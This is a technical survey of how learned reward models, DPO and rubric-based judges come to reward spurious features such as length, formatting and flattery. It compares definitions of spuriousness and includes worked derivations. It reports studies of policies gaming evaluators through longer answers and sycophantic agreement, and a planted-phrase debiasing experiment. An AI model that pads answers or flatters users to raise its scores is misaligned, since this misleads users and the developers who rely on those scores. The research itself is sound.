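# Spurious criteria in learned reward and rubric models

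## How evaluators are learned from human judgments

Developers use human judgments to teach a language model which answers people prefer. Nobody can read every answer the model writes during training, so developers collect a limited set of judgments and use them to build an evaluator, a learned system that scores responses without further human help. The two main kinds of evaluator are reward models and rubrics. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, used with a judge, a language model that decides whether a response meets each criterion.

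Any feature of a response that affects the evaluator's score is a criterion, even if no one has named it. People care about some criteria, such as accuracy, for their own sake. Others are spurious, meaning that they correlate with good answers in the training data but do not make an answer good. Well-known examples are length, formatting and agreement with the user. How such features come to affect the score depends on how developers build the evaluator, which usually starts with a pair of answers.

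### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a record of which response a person chose. The chosen response is usually written $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of preference data with language models, labelers picked the best of four responses, since someone who has already read the prompt can compare several responses with little extra effort. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

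To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward. If the two responses in a pair have the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that the first one wins is:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

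Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a win probability of about 0.73, and a two-point lead about 0.88. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

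The reward model $r_\phi$ is an estimate of the hidden reward. Developers usually start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network's weights $\phi$ to make this loss small on average over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the network scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected response two points higher instead, the loss is about 2.13, and the training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute very little to the loss. The loss depends on the two responses and which one was chosen, but it has no term for the reason behind the choice.

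### Training a policy against the score

The language model that developers train to score well is the policy, written $\pi$. For a given prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. Training aims at a high average score, less a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

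The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the responses that the policy writes, and it equals zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was fitted on, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses, scores them, subtracts the penalty, and adjusts the policy's weights to make the responses with higher resulting scores more likely.

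The objective also has an exact solution, which shows what the training is driving at:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often and one scores a single point higher, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring response about seven times as often as the other with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. This factor is the same whether the extra point comes from a correct dosage or from three more paragraphs.

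Best-of-N selection puts the same pressure on responses without changing the policy's weights. The developer draws $N$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that the KL divergence between this procedure and the reference policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Much of the literature gives this bound as the exact value, which they disprove with a model that has two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. They also show that the selected response beats a fresh draw from the reference policy at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or about 94% for $N = 16$. According to a calculation in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n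 Sampling* (2024), this win rate is within one percentage point of the best that any policy could reach at the same KL divergence. A win in these results means a higher score from the evaluator, so best-of-N selection is also this efficient when the evaluator rewards spurious criteria.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, dispenses with the separate reward model. They turn the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

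$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between rewards. It therefore cancels. What remains is a loss in which the policy is the only unknown:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

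Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on the preference pairs, without sampling or reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO still trains an evaluator, because the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy is itself a reward model, fitted to the same pairs under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. A regularity in the labelers' choices can pass straight into the policy, without an intermediate score that anyone could inspect.

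### Rubrics and judges

A rubric states its criteria in words, whereas a reward model's criteria are implicit in millions of numerical weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement and sort the ways of making them by how much of the work people do. Experts may write every criterion. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing language models, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, close to ten per conversation. Few projects can afford this, so many have a language model write the criteria, sometimes with an expert revising the draft.

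*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used a language model to generate rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The model received a reference answer for each prompt and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled by importance. A policy trained with such rubrics scored 35.9% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, compared with 32.0% for a policy trained with rubrics the model wrote without a reference answer and 34.8% for one trained with human-written rubrics.

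A third route starts from the same preference pairs that serve to fit a reward model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, call for no training of weights at all. Their procedure, Auto-Rubric, first shows a language model one pair together with the label, and has it propose criteria that would account for the choice. A judge then applies these criteria to the pair. If its verdict contradicts the label, the language model revises the criteria, for up to ten rounds. Repeating this over many pairs produces a large and repetitive pool, which the procedure compresses. It represents each criterion as a vector of numbers that reflects its meaning, and picks criteria one at a time so as to maximise a quantity called the coding rate:

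$$C(E) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E^\top E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the vectors of the selected criteria, $|R|$ is their number and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The coding rate grows with the volume that the vectors span, so adding a near-duplicate barely raises it. The procedure stopped after 70 pairs, when further criteria no longer raised the rate, and left about 60 criteria. A last step grouped them under five headings, including factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, and clear and structured presentation.

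With this rubric in its prompt, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the better response on the benchmark RewardBench2 80.9% of the time, up from 74.4% without it, which is a good result for a rubric learned from 70 pairs. But the method checks each proposed criterion by its agreement with the label, and the compression step measures only how different the criteria are from one another, so neither step separates the reasons for a labeler's choice from features that merely accompanied it. Xie and colleagues also removed each heading in turn. Removing clear presentation lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 7.1 percentage points, while removing factual accuracy lowered it by 4.4. Part of that gap may be due to overlap, since other headings can make up for a missing one, but presentation clearly contributes a good deal to predicting labels.

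Once a rubric exists, someone has to turn its verdicts into a score. Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted average, where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which produced better policies overall but leaves the effective weights unknown. Auto-Rubric also has no explicit sum, since its judge compares two responses and picks the better one. HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the score as the total points for the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points available, with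 negative scores raised to zero. On a rubric with criteria worth +8, +5 and −6, an answer that meets the +8 and −6 criteria scores 2 out of 13.

The judge is also a source of error. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studied the medical summaries that Google generates for search queries. It sent each of 41,180 criteria to GPT-4.1 in a separate request and validated graders against 6,200 grades by physicians. Such a comparison tests whether the judge applies a criterion as a physician would, but not whether the criterion belongs in the rubric.

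### Utility, label and score

Suppose a person with high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is two sentences to the effect that an occasional tablet is usually fine. The other is four paragraphs long and includes a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure medicines, a question about which medicine the person takes, and advice to check with a pharmacist. A labeler chooses the longer answer.

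Three quantities are easy to confuse here. Utility is how good each answer is by the preferences the evaluator should capture, presumably those of a patient who wants safe advice. The label is the recorded choice. The score is the number the evaluator later produces. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction in a causal diagram. In it, the true reward influences the label, but an irrelevant factor such as length can too, and the reward model learns from the label alone.

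Labels are sometimes wrong about utility for ordinary reasons. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and when two people disagree about a pair, at least one of their labels is wrong about its utility. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also acknowledges that the labelers had not written the prompts and may have misread what the users wanted. In the ibuprofen case, the label is probably right, since the longer answer is safer, but the label does not show why that answer is better.

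Longer medical answers are often more careful, and evaluators respond to the combination of length and care. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a policy whose responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Across 500 prompts and eight stages of training, longer responses met more of the criteria that require some content to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. These are correlations, and the paper does not claim that length caused the higher scores. A longer answer can include more of what a physician would want to see, but also more claims that may be false.

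Some developers now correct for length when they report results. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a formula from HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, which subtracts $c(\ell - 2000)$ from the score of an answer of $\ell$ characters. On the harder HealthBench questions, $c$ is $7.84 \times 10^{-5}$, so an answer of 4,100 characters, about the average for KMed-31B, loses about 16 points out of 100. The formula deducts the same amount whether the extra characters contain a warning about kidney damage or a polite restatement of the question.

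The same ambiguity arises in training a reward model. Suppose the chosen answer in every pair has one more unit of care and one more unit of length than the rejected answer. A network that gives two points per unit of care and none for length assigns the correct label a probability of 0.88, and so does a network that gives two points per unit of length and none for care. Their losses are identical, so the loss can't show which property the evaluator has learned to reward. Their scores diverge only on answers that are long and careless or short and careful.

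## What makes a criterion spurious

An evaluator trained on answers in which length and care always rise together may learn to reward either one. Most people would call length the spurious criterion and care the core criterion, meaning the one that utility depends on. Justifying those labels requires a test that distinguishes the two. Researchers who write about evaluators use at least four such tests, which give conflicting results even for ordinary cases such as length.

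The word "spurious" comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if neither quantity causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so they vary together, but changing the tide would not change the brightness.

A small invented data set makes the four tests easier to compare. Half of its answers are careful and have utility 1, and the other half are careless and have utility 0. Long answers make up 80% of the careful half and 20% of the careless half. Length itself has no effect on utility.

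### Four definitions

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, a method in which a language model writes fresh criteria for each prompt, define spuriousness by covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Writing $U$ for utility, a criterion $s$ is spurious if

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(s, U)| \le \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$, and a criterion $c$ is relevant if $|\mathrm{Cov}(c, U)| \ge \delta$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$. In the invented data, the covariance between being long and utility is 0.15, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. Length is therefore relevant, although it is the standard example of a spurious criterion.

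Gupta and colleagues add that a spurious feature may have correlated with utility during training and become irrelevant later, and their appendix takes the covariance over the test distribution. On the data used for fitting, a criterion with zero covariance would do little harm, since a least-squares fit on that criterion alone gives it the weight $\mathrm{Cov}(s,U)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$, which is zero. Their definition thus identifies criteria that have stopped predicting utility, and applying it requires knowing the distribution on which the evaluator will be used. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, similarly defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label.

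A core criterion can also have zero covariance with utility. Suppose a confident tone makes a correct answer more useful and a wrong answer more harmful by the same amount. If half of the answers are correct, and correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be confident, the two effects cancel and the covariance is zero, even though tone affects how useful each answer is.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, compare answers that are alike in other respects. They choose a list of measurable surface features $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and an audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which someone tests the evaluator. Feature $a_i$ is spurious if, almost everywhere on that distribution, expected utility does not depend on it once the prompt $x$ and the other features are known:

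$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_K] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid x, (a_j)_{j \neq i}]$$

Otherwise they call the feature structurally relevant. In the invented data, a careful answer has utility 1 whether it is long or short, so length is spurious if care is on the list of features. Suppose instead that the list contains only length and the number of exclamation marks, which is unrelated to care. Long answers then have an expected utility of 0.8 and short ones 0.2, so length becomes structurally relevant even though the data are the same.

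The definition also needs responses that differ in one feature and match in all the others, a condition that Lamparth and colleagues call feature realizability. They concede that this condition is fragile. A five-word answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks, bullet points or headers, so these counts cannot vary freely while length stays fixed. If the other features fully determined $a_i$, then $a_i$ would count as spurious no matter how much readers valued it.

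Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the predictor. Let $Z$ be some information that should not influence a prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the input as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with all else left alone. Counterfactual invariance means that switching $Z$ from one value to another never alters the output of the predictor $f$:

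$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

This must hold for every pair of values, except perhaps on inputs with probability zero. Wang and colleagues impose the same condition on a reward model, with the prompt and response together as the input. In the invented data, an evaluator that scores only care satisfies the condition for length, and one that scores length does not, regardless of how care and length are correlated.

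Unlike covariance and conditional expectation, which describe a feature, counterfactual invariance describes an evaluator and assumes that $Z$ should not matter. Veitch and colleagues call whether $Z$ should matter a problem-specific judgement and leave it to the analyst. They also define one special case, a purely spurious association, in which the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once $Z$ and the part of the input that $Z$ does not influence are known.

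*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) traces this causal sense to a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon and contrasts it with a purely statistical proposal. Under that proposal, a feature is spuriously correlated with the label whenever the feature alone makes one label more likely than another. Both care and length would then be spurious in the invented data. This is almost the reverse of the covariance test, under which a criterion is spurious when it fails to predict.

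The fourth definition comes from Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts, including jokes, short stories and academic papers, along with the votes, prizes and verdicts the texts received. They call a feature spurious if it "predicts labels without capturing the underlying construct we wish to measure". The construct is what utility means in each field, such as funniness for jokes. Anyone can check from the data whether a feature predicts votes for jokes, but judging whether it captures funniness also requires an account of what funniness is, which can't be settled from the votes.

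### How the correlation arises

One reason a feature may correlate with a label is that they share a cause. A writer who knows a subject well may both get the facts right and use its technical vocabulary, so the vocabulary predicts accuracy, but adding it to a wrong answer wouldn't make the answer right. Veitch and colleagues give an example from product reviews, which readers can mark as helpful. If books tend to get more positive reviews than other products, and people who buy books are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful, then positive reviews get more helpful votes because the product type affects both.

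Utility can also cause the feature. A good film leads reviewers to write approving words, and those words predict its star rating but don't make the film better. Sometimes the feature appears after the judgment, as a result of the label. On Reddit, authors add remarks such as "thanks for the gold" to jokes that are already popular, and Spangher and colleagues had to strip these out. They found a more extreme case in the *New Yorker*'s caption contest, where the finalists came from the publisher with curly quotation marks and the other entries came from a research platform with straight ones or none. A classifier ranked a finalist above another entry 99.6% of the time, and this fell to 73.0% after a first round of cleaning that did not change how funny the captions were.

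Selection is a third source. Veitch and colleagues imagine a data set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts quality in the sample even if it doesn't among all films. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that already exist in the world from those that sampling induces. Waterbirds do appear more often in front of water, but a signature that marks the pictures of one kind of bird comes from how someone assembled the collection. Spangher and colleagues had a selection problem when they compared posts that moderators had removed with posts that moderators had kept. The removed posts covered eleven months, but in most of the forums the kept posts covered less than a week, so the news events mentioned in a post helped predict whether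 moderators had removed it.

These cases can arise even when every rater judges well. Rater bias is different because the feature influences the rater's judgment. A rater who enjoys flattery will consistently pick the more flattering of two equally good answers. Wang and colleagues' causal diagram allows for this influence, and they count the resulting error as irreducible because more labels of the same kind would only repeat it.

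Experimenters can distinguish rater bias from an accidental correlation by adding flattery to a random half of the answers, changing nothing else, and collecting new labels. The new labels will favor the flattering answers if raters respond to flattery itself, but not if flattery merely accompanied good answers in the original data. However, raters would also respond if factual errors were corrected in a random half of the answers, so this experiment can't distinguish rater bias from a core criterion. Making that distinction requires knowing whether the edit made the answer better.

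The best-known test of sycophancy in a causal reward model uses a correlation that is accidental in this sense. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of cases and to the rejected one in the other 20%. Because the experimenters added the phrase themselves, it had not swayed any rater. The user in each prompt had also suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was justified. The experiment tests whether a method can remove a planted correlation, not whether it can correct for raters' preference for hearing that they are right.

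Some definitions also fail to separate human labels from the true reward. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, first describe spurious features as those "not causally related to human labels", and later as those that do not causally influence the true reward. Flattery that raters enjoy is spurious under the second description but not the first. Their method trains the causal part of the representation to predict human preference, and flattery predicts that preference.

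Raters also differ between data sets. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison in which a rule that prefers neutral answers to informative ones reproduced 58.0% of the relevant human labels in the PRISM data set, but 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Neutral answers therefore tended to win in PRISM and lose in Chatbot Arena. It is unclear from these percentages whether the raters or the prompts caused the difference.

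### Hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to seven criteria that are each more common in winning answers in the training data. For the conditional test, the other features include accuracy and completeness. Counterfactual invariance does not by itself determine whether a feature is spurious, so the invariance column shows whether the score should ignore the criterion.

| Criterion | Covariance with utility (Gupta and colleagues) | Expected utility with other features known (Lamparth and colleagues) | Should the score be invariant? (Veitch and colleagues) | Predicts labels but misses the construct (Spangher and colleagues) |
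|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Relevant if better answers also contain more of it | Spurious if readers don't mind it; relevant if it wastes their time | Yes, if it is harmless; otherwise the score should fall | Spurious |
| Length that carries added content | Relevant | Spurious if the list covers that content; relevant if not | No, because the score would ignore the content as well | Not spurious so far as length stands for completeness |
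| Bullet points | Relevant for instructions, perhaps spurious for proofs | Relevant if they help on a share of the prompts | Only on prompts where they don't help | Depends on the task |
| Citations | Relevant if accurate answers cite more | Relevant if readers use them to check claims | To their look, yes; to whether they support the claim, no | Spurious if raters reward the look of a source |
| Confident tone | Near zero if its benefits and harms cancel | Relevant if it helps correct answers and harms wrong ones | No, if tone should match certainty | Spurious if raters mistake it for knowledge |
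| Flattery the rater enjoys | Spurious if unrelated to utility | Spurious, or relevant if it misleads the user | Yes, if it is harmless; otherwise the score should fall | Spurious |
| Meaningless token planted in winning answers | Relevant in training, spurious once the planting stops | Spurious only if the other features capture all of quality | Yes | Spurious |

Two of the definitions can misclassify even a planted token, which ought to be the easiest case. Spangher and colleagues tested their audit of discovered criteria by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the jokes that people liked and 15% of those they did not. With equally many jokes of each kind, a joke with the mark is a liked one 79% of the time, and the correlation between mark and label is about 0.42. If the likes track funniness at all, a covariance test on these data classifies the mark as relevant. The conditional test can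 also fail if the list of features leaves out part of what makes a joke funny. The mark then carries information about the missing part, so expected utility depends on the mark even when the listed features are known.

The table's treatment of flattery depends on the assumption that a rater's enjoyment doesn't count towards utility. But someone who asks for encouragement before an exam may want that enjoyment, and for such a user kind words are part of a good answer. The causal process is the same in both cases, because the words please the reader, who then chooses the answer. The cases differ in the preference that the evaluator should capture.

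### Length as a partly informative feature

Length is partly spurious because it counts useful and useless words alike. In the ibuprofen example, cutting the warning about kidney damage would make the long answer worse, but cutting sentences that repeat the question would not. "Changing length alone" is therefore not a single operation, because removing words also removes their content.

A simple model shows the consequence. Let an answer's length be the sum of its content $C$ and its padding $P$, both counted in words, and let utility equal $C$. If $C$ and $P$ vary independently across the training answers, the best linear prediction of utility from length has the slope

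$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(P)}$$

With equal variances, the slope is one half. An evaluator that has learned this slope adds 50 points to an answer's score for 100 extra words. Utility rises by 100 if those words are content and by 0 if they are padding, so the evaluator is wrong about each of these edits, even though it is right on average over the training answers. Optimisation determines which edits a policy makes, and padding is usually easier to produce than content.

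Lamparth and colleagues warn that a statistical split of length, into a part that tracks utility and a remainder to discard, need not match the causal split. Suppose that writers with more to say also ramble, so that each word of content comes with half a word of padding on average. For a response with $C$ words of content, the part of length that tracks utility is then $1.5C$, and a third of it is padding.

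In causal terms, the content is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Veitch and colleagues describe an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Enthusiasm affects helpfulness through detail, so a predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the detail that enthusiasm added. Similarly, an evaluator that must be invariant to length has to ignore the kidney warning along with the padding. Wang and colleagues note a practical obstacle as well. Given a response of length 100, it is very hard to construct the response that would have existed at length 50.

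Length can also affect the score in several ways. Lamparth and colleagues list a direct effect through comprehensiveness and indirect effects through hedging and sycophancy. They measured the link with sycophancy in 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had found at fault in a quarrel. Answers that a judge classified as endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. On prompts like these, rewarding short answers may also reward agreement to some extent. Because length can affect the score directly, their definition usually classes it as structurally relevant, even when it comes from padding. They acknowledge that this misses some failures, such as when correcting for one spurious criterion makes a policy rely on length instead.

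Spangher and colleagues point out a drawback of controlling for length. A model fitted within groups of equal-length texts predicts what people choose among texts of that length, rather than what they choose overall. The difference may be small for jokes, but longer medical answers often contain a warning that shorter ones omit, so controlling for length excludes from the comparison some of what patients need.

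### One criterion, different prompts

Whether a criterion is spurious can also depend on the request. Gupta and colleagues describe a model that had learned to associate bullet points with thoroughness. When a student asks it for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe, it returns a bulleted outline that looks organised but leaves out the analysis. The same format would help someone assembling a bookcase, because the steps have to be followed in order.

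Averaging over prompts can hide the fact that a feature's effect depends on the prompt. If bullet points raise utility by one point on half of the prompts and lower it by one point on the other half, and appear equally often on both, their covariance with utility is zero, so they count as spurious everywhere under the covariance test. The conditional definition of Lamparth and colleagues holds the prompt fixed, so it captures both effects, but it still classifies each feature only once for the whole audit distribution. A feature that matters on some prompts is structurally relevant under this definition, even if it is decoration on all the others. It is more useful to classify features by kind of prompt. For example, bullet points are core for assembly instructions and spurious for an essay question that gains nothing from them.

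### Uses and missing information

The covariance test is best for monitoring an evaluator after its data have changed. To run it, someone samples recent responses, has experts rate their utility, and checks whether a criterion still predicts the ratings. New ratings are needed because the preference pairs used for training contain labels only for the old responses.

The conditional definition is useful when many named features could explain the same ratings. Applying it again requires information about utility, as well as a list of features that omits nothing important. To conclude that a feature has no direct causal effect on utility, Lamparth and colleagues must also assume that no hidden common cause links the features and utility. More preference data would not substitute for these requirements, since a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one at any sample size.

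Counterfactual invariance is the natural requirement for a trained evaluator when people can edit the feature cleanly, as with a planted token or an opening phrase. Checking it requires both the original and the edited response, but ordinary data contain only one version, so Veitch and colleagues say the condition cannot be checked from observed data. They derive statistical substitutes, but the right one depends on how the correlation arose. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) runs into the same difficulty with a definition based on whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a label. Necessity and sufficiency are also counterfactual, and estimating them requires at least that a person go through edited examples.

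Spangher and colleagues' definition is the most helpful for screening labels before training, because it separates labels from utility and so covers rater bias. However, it assumes an agreed definition of the construct, which may not exist. Lamparth and colleagues report a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with a shared rubric. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to interviews, the consistent differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so one psychiatrist may consider a criterion spurious when another considers it central.

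A workable definition for evaluators learned from human judgments combines the labels of the fourth test with the edits of the third. A criterion is spurious if it predicts utility or labels in the training data, but changing it alone would leave utility unchanged. By this definition, the planted token is spurious, and so is flattery that gives the user nothing of value, even when raters reward it. Whether length is spurious depends on which words are added or removed. To apply the definition, someone who can recognise a better answer has to compare a response before and after the edit. A preference pair made of two independently written answers does not provide that comparison.

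## How training puts weight on spurious criteria

Training adjusts an evaluator's weights so that its scores predict the labels as well as possible, and a feature gains weight if it improves those predictions. Training never compares a response with an edited copy of itself, so an evaluator can learn to reward length even if every labeler ignores it, as long as length helps predict their labels.

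### Length as a second measurement of quality

Suppose the utility $u$ of answers has mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator can't observe utility, but it has two indirect measurements. One is evidence $c$ about the content, such as its judgment of whether the claims are correct. This evidence equals $u$ plus noise with variance 1. The other is length $s$, which equals $u$ plus independent noise with variance 4. Length tracks utility because careful authors write longer answers, and the noise in length comes from padding, which adds no utility. All of these quantities are normally distributed.

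The best linear score weights each measurement by the inverse of its noise variance:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{1 \cdot c + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot s}{1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} = 0.444\,c + 0.111\,s$$

The first 1 in the denominator is the inverse of the variance of $u$, and it pulls the estimate towards the average answer. This score explains 55.6% of the variance of utility, compared with 50% for the best score based on $c$ alone. The gap would be the same on new answers by the same authors, so a developer who compares the two scores on held-out answers will keep the one that rewards length.

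If length later varies independently of utility, with the same variance as before, the score explains only 43.2%, less than a score that ignores length. Adding nine units of padding to an answer raises its score by 1 but doesn't change its utility.

The evaluator puts more weight on length when its other evidence is noisier. With a noise variance of 4 in $c$, it gives length a weight of 0.167, the same as it gives $c$. With a noise variance of 1/4, the weight on length falls to 0.048, and with no noise it is zero, because $c$ then equals utility and length adds no information. For example, word count is more useful to an evaluator that cannot judge whether a warning about ibuprofen and kidney damage is correct.

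Reward models learn from pairs of answers, but the best weights stay the same because subtracting one answer from another doubles every variance. If raters choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to $u$, a reward model that adds up $c$ and $s$ still weights them four to one, although the overall scale changes. If some raters occasionally pick at random, both weights shrink in proportion, so these errors do not favor length. The reliance on length comes from noise in what the evaluator observes about each answer, not from noise in the labels.

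### Mean bias and leakage

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how DPO comes to rely on spurious features. They assume a log-linear policy, whose log-probability for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features plus a constant for the prompt. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the feature differences between the chosen and rejected responses. With $\beta = 1$, its loss is the same as that of a reward model that is a weighted sum of the same features, so the analysis covers such reward models too.

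Take one core feature and one spurious feature, and let $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ be their differences, chosen minus rejected. If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ are the changes in the two weights from the reference policy, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\theta_c \Delta c + \theta_s \Delta s)\big)$$

Both changes are zero at the start, so the model gives every choice a probability of one half. The average gradient is then $-\frac{\beta}{2}(\mu_c, \mu_s)$, where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences over the training pairs. If chosen answers are longer on average, the first training step raises the weight on length.

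Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) describe an extreme case in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They wanted a model to answer questions about a set of documents more accurately, so they used a gold answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the two answers agreed on the facts and differed only in style, such as length and wording. The chosen response therefore had the gold style in every pair, but only about a third of the pairs contained a factual error to correct. Standard DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy.

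Later steps can undo an early gain in weight, so the size of the first step does not settle where training ends. To find the end point, Moya and colleagues assume that the quantity inside $\sigma$ stays well below 1 in size, and replace the logistic curve with a straight line. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ be the averages of $\Delta c^2$ and $\Delta s^2$, and let $\Sigma_{cs}$ be the average of $\Delta c\,\Delta s$. With one feature of each kind, their solution simplifies to

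$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The term with $\mu_s$ is the mean spurious bias. It is positive when chosen answers have more of the spurious feature than rejected ones. The term with $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the correlation leakage, which appears when the spurious feature rises and falls with the core feature. The table shows how the terms combine when $\beta = \Sigma_{cc} = \Sigma_{ss} = 1$ and $\mu_c = 0.03$.

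| Training pairs | $\mu_s$ | $\Sigma_{cs}$ | Core weight $\theta_c$ | Spurious weight $\theta_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers are longer, and length is unrelated to care | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Chosen answers are no longer on average, but length goes with care | 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Chosen answers are longer exactly as far as they are more careful | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |

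Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight meant for the core features passing into spurious ones. However, the leakage term has a minus sign, so a positive correlation between length and care lowers the weight on length. In the table's second row, chosen answers are more careful than rejected ones but not longer, even though careful answers tend to be long. Among equally careful answers, the shorter one must therefore win more often, so the model learns to penalise length.

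### When labels depend only on core features

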